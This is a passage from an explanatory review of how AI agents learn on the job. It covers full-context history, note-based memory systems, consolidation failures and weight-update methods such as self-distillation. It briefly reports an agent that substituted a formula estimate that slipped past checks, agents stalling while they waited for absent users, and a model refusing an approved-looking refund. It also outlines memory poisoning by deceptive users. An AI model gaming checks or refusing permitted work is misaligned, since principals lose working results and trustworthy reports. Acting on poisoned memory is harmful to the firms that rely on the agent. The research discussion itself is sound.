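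The gains also reflect both speed and correctness. On the software and database tasks, a correct answer scores higher if the agent took fewer steps, and a wrong answer scores zero. Much of the improvement on the database task did come from fewer failures, since the agent often scored zero without history but rarely with it.

All five models that had the full conversation in context scored higher with it than without it on the radio, database and sales tasks. On the other three tasks, history lowered the score in 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Several of these differences are small enough to be chance, but Gemini 3 Flash won only about half as much at poker with its history as without it. A long record can evidently mislead a model. But the researchers ran each combination without history only once, so a lucky run could exaggerate such a drop.

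### The full record against compressed ones

The benchmark also tests Patel's point about compression, because some of the systems kept a shorter version of their history. In the table, a notepad is a page of notes that the model rewrites as it works, Mem0 extracts facts and retrieves the relevant ones later, and ACE maintains a playbook of advice. The fourth column comes from the public leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*, published by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark. The figures there differ slightly.

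| Model | How the system kept its history | Gain | Gain on leaderboard | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full context | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 24.1% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 22.4% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full context | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 18.9% | $18 |
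| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 7.7% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 15.6% | $14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Full context | 19.5% ± 4.1 | 19.5% | $50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Full context | 16.4% ± 3.8 | 15.5% | $8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% ± 3.0 | 8.1% | $13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full context | 6.2% ± 3.8 | 3.6% | $15 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems, but it is safer to conclude that compressing the record into text gave no consistent advantage over keeping all of it. Full context did beat ACE, which cost more than three times as much with the same model and gained less than half as much. But Mem0 matched full context with GPT-5.4 and is ahead of it on the leaderboard, and the margins of error of the five systems with the highest gains overlap.

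This is only limited evidence against Patel's view that compression helps a learner generalise, because he means compression into the model's weights, which the benchmark didn't test. Parth Asawa, who led the project, also expects weight updates to do better eventually. In an August 2026 talk, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, he suggested that a model may become too confident in notes it has already written and find it harder to revise them when new information arrives. He called this an intuition he hadn't yet checked against specific failures.

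### When the record goes out of date

A complete record contains facts that are no longer true. The database task tests this directly. The agent answers questions about Amazon products and can run up to 15 exploratory queries for each question. It has to find out, for example, that one product group lists its prices in cents and the others in dollars. After question 20, Electronics products get a new column with updated prices, but the old column stays. A query that uses the old column still runs and returns an outdated price without any error message.

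The test software tells the agents about the migration and marks their wrong answers as wrong, but many still struggled to give up what they had learned earlier. In an interview for Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026), Asawa described models that settled on an early belief and hardly revised it when the evidence changed. The same could happen in the accounts department if the sister company's share rose from 40% to 45%. The record would contain a year of correct entries at 40% and one message about the new share.

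Asawa and colleagues split each system's gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first problem after a change, when the agent has only its older knowledge. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow, once the agent has some experience of the new conditions. Each part is weighted by its number of problems, and the two add up to the total gain. Since only 2 of the 40 database questions are the first of their kind, stability will usually look small next to plasticity, so it is more informative to compare the same part between systems.

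Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest stability but adapted less well to new information. Claude Code and the agents with full context adapted fastest. GPT-5.4 with full context had almost no stability, so nearly all of its gain came after it had seen the new conditions. An agent like that would often get the first case after a change wrong, even if it recovered quickly.

Agents can also react too strongly to the latest result. In one sales run, an agent with its whole history available scored 0.945, decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. After its next score, 0.936, it decided that it had underestimated demand for the same product and forecast growth of about 16% a year, up to 580. Each score covered 75 forecasts together and the two were almost equal, so neither score supported a conclusion about the bed frame.

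### Longer periods and newer models

The benchmark's sequences have between 12 and 120 problems, far fewer than an employee handles in six months. Asawa says it is an open question whether full context would still work over hundreds or thousands of problems. The benchmark also has no human score, so nobody can say how far a 25% gain falls short of what a person would achieve. Snorkel AI is working on a human score for some of the tasks.

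Newer models have replaced those in the table, but the leaderboard still lists the original 12 systems. Anthropic has run the benchmark with Claude Fable 5, which managed its own memory. Asawa said in a Snorkel AI interview that it did better than systems built on Opus or Sonnet. He expects developers to fix many of the problems with outdated beliefs during 2026.

Some evidence about longer periods comes from *EdgeBench* (2026), in which ByteDance's Seed research team let agents work on each of 134 tasks for up to 12 hours. The average score after t hours closely followed the curve

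S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where S_max is the ceiling that the score approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of that ceiling, and β describes how sharply the score rises. For Claude Opus 4.8, the ceiling was 55%, t_mid was 0.8 hours and β was 0.93. The formula gives a score of about 30% after one hour and 51% after twelve. Another twelve hours would add only about two points, if the curve continued in the same way.

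Agents therefore seem to pick up most of what they will learn about a task within hours, and a record of those hours would fit in the context window far more easily than a record of six months. But each of these agents worked on one task without interruption. In an office, more and more of the remaining failures come from situations that arise once a month or once a year, and a record of the first few hours would contain hardly any of them.

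## Written memory: notes, rules and procedures

A note about the cleaning bill takes up far less room than the session it came from. If an agent writes ten 30-token lessons a day, six months of lessons come to 37,500 tokens, whereas even the smallest full record came to 12.5 million. A note from last year can therefore still be available for the annual tax filing. But someone has to decide what to write down, and the agent has to find the note again and act on it.

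Some commercial agents already keep such notes. Claude Code, for example, keeps notes of its users' corrections. Researchers have built more elaborate systems, with fixed rules for when the agent writes a lesson and how it finds that lesson later. Most of the evidence on whether written memory works comes from experiments with those systems.

### One lesson from start to finish

Suppose the manager has just corrected the entry for the cleaning bill. The agent, or a separate call to the same model, first reads the record of the session and works out what to learn from it. It can learn the wrong lesson. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that had to look up distances on a map website. The site sometimes failed to load, so an agent estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest path across a sphere. The estimate was occasionally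 close enough to pass. The agent saved the formula as a strategy and used it more and more often instead of the site's route planner.

Next, the agent has to write down the lesson and when it applies. "The sister company pays 40% of the cleaning bill" is a good lesson, but "Split bills with the sister company" would cause errors in the entries for stationery. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, saw lessons lose their conditions in a simulated household. Two kinds of task there differ only in whether the agent must clean an object before putting it away, and lessons from one kind misled agents on the other.

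The harness then stores the lesson. It can append the lesson as a new entry or have the model rewrite the whole memory to include it. Rewriting keeps the memory short but can lose earlier lessons. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which a model rewrote a memory of 18,282 tokens into one of 122. The agent's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved with no memory.

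When the next bill arrives, the agent needs the lesson in its prompt. The harness can include all of a small memory, but with a large one it usually compares the new task with each stored lesson and retrieves the few that are closest in meaning. An invoice headed "facilities services, June" may not be close enough to a note about cleaning for the harness to retrieve the note. As the store grows, the harness picks the same small number of lessons from a larger set. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "functional forgetting" for when a lesson is still in the store but no longer ranks high enough to reach the prompt.

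Even with the lesson in its prompt, the agent may not apply it. Failures to retrieve or apply lessons do more lasting damage than failures to write them. An agent that misses half its chances to write a lesson learns more slowly, but it gets there eventually. An agent that uses a stored lesson only half the time will keep making the mistake however much experience it has. In the simple model of accumulating lessons, an agent failed 30% of the time without a lesson (u) and 2% of the time with one (v). If it uses the lesson with probability w, its failure rate in a familiar situation is

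wv + (1 − w)u

With w = 95% this is 3.4%, and with w = 50% it is 16%.

Lessons also need revising. If the sister company's share rises to 45% and the agent only adds a second note, both notes will match the next cleaning bill equally well. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that outdated knowledge often fails without any obvious sign because it is still on topic.

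### Four systems and their first results

Four systems that researchers often test differ in what they store and in how they change it.

| System | What it stores | When it changes the store | What reaches the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) | Step-by-step procedures from successful tasks | After each success, it adds the procedure unless it already has it | All procedures |
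| ReasoningBank | Short strategies, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the details | After each task, successful or not, it adds new strategies | The strategies closest to the task |
| Mem0 | Separate facts | It extracts facts and merges them with older ones as it saves | The relevant facts |
| ACE | A playbook of tips, code and common mistakes, with counts of how often each entry helped or misled | It adds entries, updates the counts and removes near-duplicates | The playbook |

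In the accounts department, AWM might save the steps for posting a shared bill, and Mem0 might save the 40% share. ReasoningBank might save the advice to check for cost-sharing before posting any bill for the building. ACE could keep all three as separate entries in its playbook. The playbook may need a limit, because ACE's published code adds entries without effectively removing any, according to *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026). That paper capped the playbook at 100 entries.

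*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports gains on WebArena, a set of browser tasks on copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. The method raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7% to 53.9% and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. On a set of real software bugs, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 54.0% to 57.4%. Nobody told the agents whether they had succeeded. A model judged each attempt, and on the shopping tasks it was right only 72.7% of the time. In simulations, judges with accuracy between 70% and 90% gave similar results, which is encouraging for firms that can't check everything.

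AWM's early results were mixed. Ye and colleagues cite an increase in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's WebArena score from 32.7% to 36.3%. When Ouyang and colleagues used AWM for comparison, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 3.6 points but lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by about one.

ACE had the largest gain. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested it with the model DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps such as email by writing code. The average score rose from 42.4% to 56.1% when the agent started with an empty playbook and learned during the test from signals such as whether its code ran. It reached 59.4% when the agent first studied a separate set of tasks with correct answers, going over them up to five times. But when the task was labelling items in financial documents, where a wrong label doesn't produce an error the way faulty code can, an agent that never saw the correct answers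 scored 67.3% with its playbook and 70.7% without it.

Mem0 has no comparable early figure. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) explains that developers have tested it and similar systems mainly with questions about long conversations. An agent that can correctly answer "what share does the sister company pay?" may still post the invoice wrongly.

### A second look with a stronger agent

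Ye and colleagues at Salesforce repeated the browser experiments with AWM and ReasoningBank, using a newer model, GPT-5-mini. They added two harder benchmarks: VisualWebArena, which requires the agent to interpret images, and SCUBA, which consists of office tasks in customer management software. They ran every setting three times and gave the memory system the true outcome of each attempt.

| Benchmark | No memory | AWM | ReasoningBank |
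|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, usual order | 54.8% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| WebArena, first shuffled order | 54.8% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| VisualWebArena, usual order | 54.9% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| SCUBA, usual order | 29.7% | 28.0% | 31.1% |

ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points on WebArena could easily be chance (p = 0.23). Shuffling the tasks turned the gain into an average loss of 4.5 points. On VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank was less sensitive to task order, but AWM again did worse. These results come from only two shuffled orders, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

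The usual order may help because the early tasks are easier. In two of the plotted task sets, the agent without memory solved about 75% of the first tasks but less than 40% of those after the 150th. An agent that starts with easy tasks writes its first lessons mostly from successes. If the tasks are shuffled, it may write them from failures it doesn't understand, and those lessons affect all its later tasks. An employer could give an agent simple invoices for its first few weeks, as many do with a new clerk, but can't choose when a supplier goes bankrupt.

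Memory also made results less predictable. The spread between runs increased in 17 of the 24 combinations of memory system and task group. On tasks that involved GitLab, a site for managing code, the gap between the best and worst run was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. The count of 17 is suggestive at best, because three runs give only a rough estimate of spread and both memory systems are compared against the same baseline runs. A plausible cause is that agents save lessons at different times. The agent that happened to save the distance formula early used it more often than agents that saved it late. A firm's agent goes through the firm's work only once, so its reliability would depend partly on which lessons it happened to write in its first weeks.

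Many of the lessons recommended actions that the agents couldn't take. The agents could only use a browser, yet they kept saving advice to fetch data through an API, an interface for programs. Across three runs on WebArena, they also saved 26 lessons about asking the user for confirmation, though no user was there to answer. Some agents that followed this advice waited until their time ran out. Asking for confirmation would often be good advice in an office, where the agent can ask a manager, but the component that wrote the lessons had too little information about the setting to distinguish the two cases.

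To test this explanation, Ye and colleagues gave that component the grading criteria, a list of failed clicks and a clear description of what the agent could do. ReasoningBank's success rate with the first shuffled order rose from 49.8% to 52.7%. The researchers calculated that the changes recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling. The agent still did worse with memory than without it, and nobody has explained the rest of the loss.

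### How rewriting spoils good lessons

Consolidation means rewriting many stored episodes into fewer, more general lessons. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested whether it does harm even when the agent has only good experience to learn from. They used puzzles based on ARC-AGI, in which the solver looks at a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 puzzles in one set without memory. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions and had it write lessons from the same puzzles.

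The model still solved all 19 puzzles after 50 rounds when it wrote its lessons from all of them at once, but it solved only 10 (52.6%) by the tenth round when it updated its memory after each puzzle. The paper's abstract describes a failure rate of 54%, but its graph shows 52.6% as the share of puzzles solved. Choosing puzzles that a model has already solved can exaggerate a later decline, because some of the first successes may have been lucky. That cannot be the main cause here, because the model kept solving the same puzzles when it wrote its lessons all at once.

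The researchers also repeated the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least some of the time. Its average success rate was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten.

The same decline appeared on more practical tasks. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent with procedures from AWM completed 64% of purchases after 8 examples but 20% after 128, which was also its rate with no memory. A single bad procedure can cause part of such a loss. In one WebShop memory, a procedure led the agent to keep clicking to the next page of results when it should have bought the item, and deleting that procedure raised the success rate.

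Newer models manage their notes better but don't avoid the decline. In the next test, the models worked in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, and could freely inspect, revise and delete their memory. This setup resembles how commercial agents edit their own notes more closely than a fixed rewriting procedure does.

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | Score after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
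| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

By the end, Sonnet 5 still scored higher with memory than without it, GLM 5.2 was back at its starting score, and the other two had fallen below their no-memory scores. Some decline from a peak is normal, because the best score in a series is partly luck. If the scores come from 50 test puzzles, as in the benchmark's usual set-up, GPT-5.5's initial gain amounts to one puzzle. Its later drop to ten points below its no-memory score is harder to attribute to chance.

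### Keeping the evidence behind a lesson

If consolidation loses information, agents should do better with the original records than with the lessons drawn from them. The researchers tested this on AppWorld and ALFWorld, the simulated household. The table compares an agent that had records of earlier attempts in its prompt with agents that had only the lessons ACE or AWM drew from such attempts.

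| Test and model | No memory | Records | ACE | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 73% | 65% | 68% |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4-Mini | 52% | 59% | 52% | 52% |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 66% | 74% | 68% |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-Mini | 54% | 90% | 79% | 65% |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5-Mini | 52% | 81% | 60% | 48% |
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 92% | 73% | 81% |

The records did better than either kind of lesson drawn from them in five of these six comparisons. The exception was Haiku on AppWorld, where ACE did better. A version of ACE that had access to correct answers also did slightly better than the records with Qwen, reaching 76%.

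Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tested which part of the updating does the damage. With GPT-5.4 and a memory that the model could rewrite after every puzzle, accuracy after 400 steps was 43.2%. Preventing the model from changing or deleting old entries raised it to 50.0%. Hiding the old entries while the model wrote new ones raised it further, to 70.0%, and keeping the raw records without writing any lessons gave 76.6%. The researchers call rewriting the most damaging single step, but judging by these figures, the influence of old lessons on new ones seems to matter more. Once the agent has written that the sister company shares every bill for the building, it may interpret the next invoice accordingly and write another wrong lesson. Deleting entries was useful, as accuracy was 64.0% when the model could add and delete entries but not edit them.

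Agents that could choose between keeping a record and turning it into a lesson mostly kept the record, and did better than agents that had to write lessons at every step. But the researchers accept that agents can't keep everything forever, because the records grow without limit. One compromise is to keep a short lesson in the prompt with a pointer to the session it came from. The agent could then check the manager's exact words before applying the 40% share to an unusual bill.

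### When a fact changes, and what memory costs

Rewriting is useful when the old information is wrong. Mishra and Mishra's benchmark, MERIT, tests this with series of four to six sessions in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. For example, a customer and the agent might agree on a partial refund in one session and change the amount in a later one, before the agent has to issue the refund. The amount appears only in the earlier conversations, so an agent without memory almost always fails. The researchers built their own simple version of each type of memory, so the scores don't describe any particular product.

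The table shows success rates on tasks where a fact had changed. Each range covers the three kinds of work.

| Type of memory | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the closest past records | 30–95% | 45–70% | 37–70% |
| Summary that the model rewrites after every session | 100% | 90–100% | 80–100% |
| Store of facts, where a new value replaces the old one | 70–100% | 90–100% | 90–93% |

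Searching past records often retrieved both the old value and the new one, with nothing to show which was current. GPT-4.1 mini had the latest value in its prompt in 55 such cases but acted on it in only 30. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the automatic check missed some values that the agent had reformatted. Even so, the rate is close to that of the agent that uses its lessons half the time. A memory that combined the fact store with the search did worse than the fact store alone, because the search brought the old values back. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, showed the same problem in a smaller test on customer support tasks, scoring 75% with search and 100% with each of the other two.

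In these tests, a summary that the model constantly rewrote was among the best types of memory, whereas constant rewriting ruined the lessons about puzzles. The content and the number of updates probably explain the difference. A refund amount has one current value, and the model had to retain a few such facts through half a dozen sessions. A lesson about puzzles has to stay accurate through hundreds of updates and apply to cases that look different from one another. A firm might therefore want its agent to overwrite facts, such as the sister company's share, but add new procedures without changing the old ones.

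MERIT also records what memory costs. On the simplest customer support tasks, an average session cost $0.00046 without memory, $0.00066 with the fact store and $0.00126 when the agent reread every past session. Memory pays for itself when a completed task is worth more than

extra cost per task / increase in the chance of success

The fact store raised success from 0% to 100% on tasks that needed a remembered fact, so the threshold is about 0.02 cents. If only one task in a hundred needed such a fact, the threshold would be about two cents, which is still very little for office work.

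Mistakes caused by memory can cost far more than the memory itself. Suppose an outdated entry leads to a wrong payment once in a thousand tasks, and each wrong payment costs $50 to fix. That comes to five cents a task, or 250 times the price of the fact store. Mishra and Mishra deliberately added outdated entries to measure their effect. With up to 30% of the records outdated, success fell by 25 percentage points with the combined memory and by 20 points with the fact store, though the fact store result could be chance given how many comparisons the researchers made. Contradictory and irrelevant entries had small effects that could also be chance.

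### False entries and where they came from

An entry may also have been false from the start, because the agent misunderstood something or someone deliberately misled it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is worse for an agent with memory. In an ordinary session, a false statement can do harm only until the session ends. Once the agent has saved it, it can affect a task weeks later, when the person who supplied it is no longer involved. Checking each new prompt doesn't help, because the false statement is in the agent's memory and the prompt itself looks normal.

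To repair such damage, a firm needs to know who supplied each entry and when, which later lessons the agent derived from it, and what the agent did because of it. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works and found that researchers had paid more attention to accumulating and retrieving memories than to correcting or undoing them.

Some models take the source of a memory into account. When Mishra and Mishra tested Claude Opus 4.8 on customer support tasks where the refund amount had changed, it succeeded only 75% of the time, even with every past session in its prompt. It quoted the correct amount but sometimes refused to pay it without a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the new amount was its own messages repeating what the customer had claimed. This counts as a failure on the benchmark, but a firm might prefer the refusal, since a dishonest customer could otherwise raise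 a refund by claiming a higher amount. A note that the manager had approved the new amount would have given the agent better grounds to pay. This was one small test, so it doesn't show how often other models would refuse.

### Why some experiments succeed

These results seem hard to reconcile with the experiment at the simulated bank, where corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 14.9 points. In Continual Learning Bench, Mem0 also helped GPT-5.4 about as much as the full record did.

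One difference is that the bank's lessons contained things the agent couldn't work out for itself. The bank's rules were invented, so no model could have learned them in training. WebArena's sites resemble ordinary shops and forums, which a better model can navigate without help. On the same 684 tasks, GPT-5-mini without memory scored 55.3%, slightly more than the 53.9% that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached with ReasoningBank. Advice about how to use such sites could add little for a model this capable, and could still distract it. At the bank, the stronger of the two models gained more from corrections than the weaker one, so better models don't make every kind of lesson redundant.

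The content of the feedback matters as well. After a failure, the bank's agents received the correct sequence of actions, whereas Ye and colleagues' agents learned only whether they had passed and had to guess the reason. But good feedback isn't enough, because the agents in the puzzle experiments had the correct solutions and their memories still got worse. Those agents could reword or merge their lessons hundreds of times, while the bank's software saved a rule only if the rule kept the important details word for word.

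The bank's agents also met the same tasks again, so rules specific to a task could help them. Ye and colleagues' agents met each task once per run, so a lesson could help only if it carried over to a different task. The bank's lessons didn't measurably help with new tasks either.

No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, and the studies also differ in their models and tasks, so this explanation is only plausible. A direct test would give the bank's agents the same corrections but have them rewrite their rules after every conversation. If their success rate then rose and fell as the rate on the puzzles did, rewriting would be the likely cause.

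The cleaning bill meets all the favourable conditions, but an editor's sense of what amuses an audience meets hardly any of them. An agent couldn't learn it from a single clip. It would have to infer it from dozens of reactions and keep adjusting its notes as more came in. Current models most often spoil what they have learned during this step, which is called consolidation.

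## Updating the weights of a deployed agent

Some knowledge, such as an editor's sense of what amuses an audience, is hard to put in a note, and agents tend to make such notes worse when they revise them. Some researchers conclude that lessons have to go into the agent's weights. Training already turns large amounts of text into abilities that nobody wrote down as rules, so further training on an agent's own work might do the same for what it learns in a particular workplace. The agent could then use those lessons without having to look them up.

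### The case for storing lessons in the weights

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) compares a model with someone who once attended a lecture on machine learning. Years later, that person can't recall the lecturer's first word but still has the intuition they gained. A standard language model instead keeps every detail of its prompt available and needs more computation for each new token as the prompt grows. Patel similarly argues that people learn by compressing experience.

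Skills are also harder to look up than facts. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) accept that searching a store of documents is the natural way to supply facts, but they doubt that it would work as well for coding and reasoning, where it is hard to tell which past episode is relevant.

The evidence gives little reason to change an agent's weights to teach it facts. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. They asked it direct questions about articles on the disasters and indirect ones, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025. In self-distillation, the model learns from a better-informed copy of itself.

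| How the model got the information | Direct questions, all details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| The right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation stored the facts in the weights in a form the model could reason with, but putting the article in the prompt worked at least as well and required no training. The comparison favours the prompt in one respect, because the test software always picked the right article, while an agent searching its notes may not. For a fact like the sister company's 40% share, a weight update would mainly help by avoiding failed searches. The argument for updating weights is stronger for skills than for facts.

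### How new learning damages old abilities

The basic mechanism of catastrophic forgetting takes one line of calculus. Training measures a model's errors with a number called the loss and moves the weights in the direction that reduces it. If L_new is the loss on the new task, one step changes the weights from θ to θ − η∇L_new, where the gradient ∇L_new points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. For a small step, the loss on an old task changes by about

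−η(∇L_old · ∇L_new)

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product in brackets is positive and performance on the old task improves too. If they are at right angles, the product is zero and performance on the old task doesn't change. If they point in broadly opposite directions, the product is negative and performance on the old task gets worse. The training step uses no information about the old task, so nothing prevents this.

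Suppose a tiny model predicts what share of a bill the sister company pays. It uses one weight, a, for every bill for the building and adds a second, b, only for cleaning bills. It predicts a for stationery, where the right answer is 0%, and a + b for cleaning, where the right answer is 40%. It starts with a = 0.1 and b = 0. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is (0.1, 0) for stationery and (−0.3, −0.3) for cleaning. The dot product of these gradients is −0.03, so training on the cleaning bill will make the stationery predictions worse.

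| | Cleaning (correct: 40%) | Stationery (correct: 0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% |
| One step on the cleaning bill, η = 0.1 | 16% | 13% |
| One step on the cleaning bill, η = 0.5 | 40% | 25% |
| One step that changes only b, η = 1 | 40% | 10% |

With η = 0.1, the formula predicts that the stationery loss will rise by 0.003, but the actual rise is 0.00345. The difference comes from curvature, which the formula ignores. Curvature also explains why a model can forget a task it has learned perfectly. The gradient of that task's loss is zero, so the formula predicts no damage, but larger or repeated steps still move the weights away from the best values for that task.

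The third row is the numerical version of the bad note "split bills with the sister company". The model learned the right answer for cleaning partly by changing a weight that stationery also uses. The two tasks don't inherently conflict, because a = 0 and b = 0.4 would get both bills right. Training on old and new bills together, which researchers call replay, would find those values. Lin and colleagues consider replay inefficient because the more experience a model has, the more old examples it has to be retrained on. The alternatives are to change only weights that other tasks hardly use, as in the last row, or to keep the model's behaviour close to what it was.

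### Sparse memory finetuning

A real model has billions of weights, and nobody knows in advance which ones correspond to b. Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used a design that makes this easier to determine. They replaced part of one middle layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots, each holding a small set of trainable numbers. The model reads only a tiny fraction of the slots for each token.

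When a new fact arrives, the method counts which slots the model reads while processing it. It then gives each slot the score

(slot's share of the reads) × log((B + 1) / (B_slot + 1))

where B is 1,000 batches of ordinary text and B_slot is the number of those batches in which the model also read that slot. A slot that the model uses for everything, perhaps for grammar, scores zero. Training changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores and leaves the rest of the model alone.

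The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and then tested it on other general-knowledge questions. Its score on these questions fell by 89% when training could change all the weights, by 71% with a small add-on called an adapter, and by 11% with the sparse method, which learned at least as many of the new facts. However, the model was weak even before this training. Its ordinary version started at about 0.14 out of 1, judging by runs in which training had almost no effect.

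The original method also requires a model that had memory slots from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to already trained models. It reports that these models learned quickly and forgot very little, while fully fine-tuned models learned little and became much worse at solving school maths problems.

### Self-distillation

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce someone else's answers. Those answers may be worded very differently from the model's own, so training changes a lot of behaviour that has nothing to do with the lesson. Shenfeld and colleagues avoid this by using the same model as teacher and student. The teacher sees a task x together with an expert's demonstration c, and the student sees only the task. The student writes an answer, and training then reduces

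D_KL(π_θ(y | x) ‖ π(y | x, c))

which measures how far the student's probabilities for an answer y are from the teacher's. In the accounts department, the teacher would be the agent with the manager's correction in its prompt, and the student would be the agent next month without it.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. The last two columns give its average score on six tests of older abilities, which was 65.5% before any training.

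| New skill | Before | After fine-tuning | After self-distillation | Older abilities, fine-tuning | Older abilities, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1% | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
| Choosing a tool call | 42.9% | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 30.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

On average, the model learned more and forgot far less with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning. But after the chemistry training, it got worse at following instructions, which would matter for an agent. Its score fell from 74.3% to 66.8% with self-distillation and to 35.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers taught one model all three skills in succession, it kept the earlier skills with self-distillation but lost them with ordinary fine-tuning.

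The method depends on how well the model learns from its prompt. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better on chemistry with a 7-billion one and seven points better with a 14-billion one. The trend is encouraging for the much larger models behind commercial agents. The method takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. All the training used expert demonstrations, about 20,000 of them for the medical skill, whereas the manager gave only one correction. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from imperfect demonstrations and from users' conversations to future work.

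A related method, SDPO, needs no expert. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) explains that SDPO's teacher sees feedback such as error messages, which is closer to what an agent gets at work. The evidence conflicts on whether SDPO prevents forgetting. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that, after training on a set of programming problems, SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that SDPO forgot more than GRPO in continual training and sometimes collapsed.

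The two results may be compatible, since the first comes from training on one set of problems and the second from continual training. Wang and colleagues traced the failures partly to a loop in which teacher and student reinforce each other's quirks, so damage could accumulate. Shenfeld and colleagues had seen similar instability when the teacher was an exact copy of the current student, and prevented it with a teacher that changed more slowly. Wang and colleagues conclude that self-distillation works when the teacher is stable and its guidance reliable. An agent that learns from its own diagnosis of an error message often has neither a stable teacher nor reliable guidance. GRPO may be safer, but it compares several attempts at the same task, and an agent working in an office usually gets only one.

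### Models that write their own training data

A single correction gives an agent very little to train on. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which the model generates more training text from what it is given. The model writes a self-edit, which spells out the implications of a passage, and then trains on the passage and the self-edit together. Reinforcement learning improves the self-edits by rewarding those that best help the updated model answer questions about the passage.

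The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B without the passage in its prompt. Training on the passage alone barely raised its accuracy, from 32.7% to 33.5%. Training on self-edits that the model wrote before reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 39.7%, and using those it wrote afterward raised it to 47.0%. This was slightly higher than the 46.3% reached with implications written by the much larger GPT-4.1. When the model was trained on 200 passages together, SEAL's score was 43.8%.

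A model that expands its own training material can also add errors to it. If the agent wrongly infers from the manager's correction that the sister company shares every bill for the building, and writes that into the material, training puts the mistake into the weights. A person can find and delete a false note, but has no comparable way to find an error among billions of weights.

SEAL also did well on visual puzzles, where the model chose how to vary the examples and which training settings to use. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before. But the test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because a small model could solve them with the right settings.

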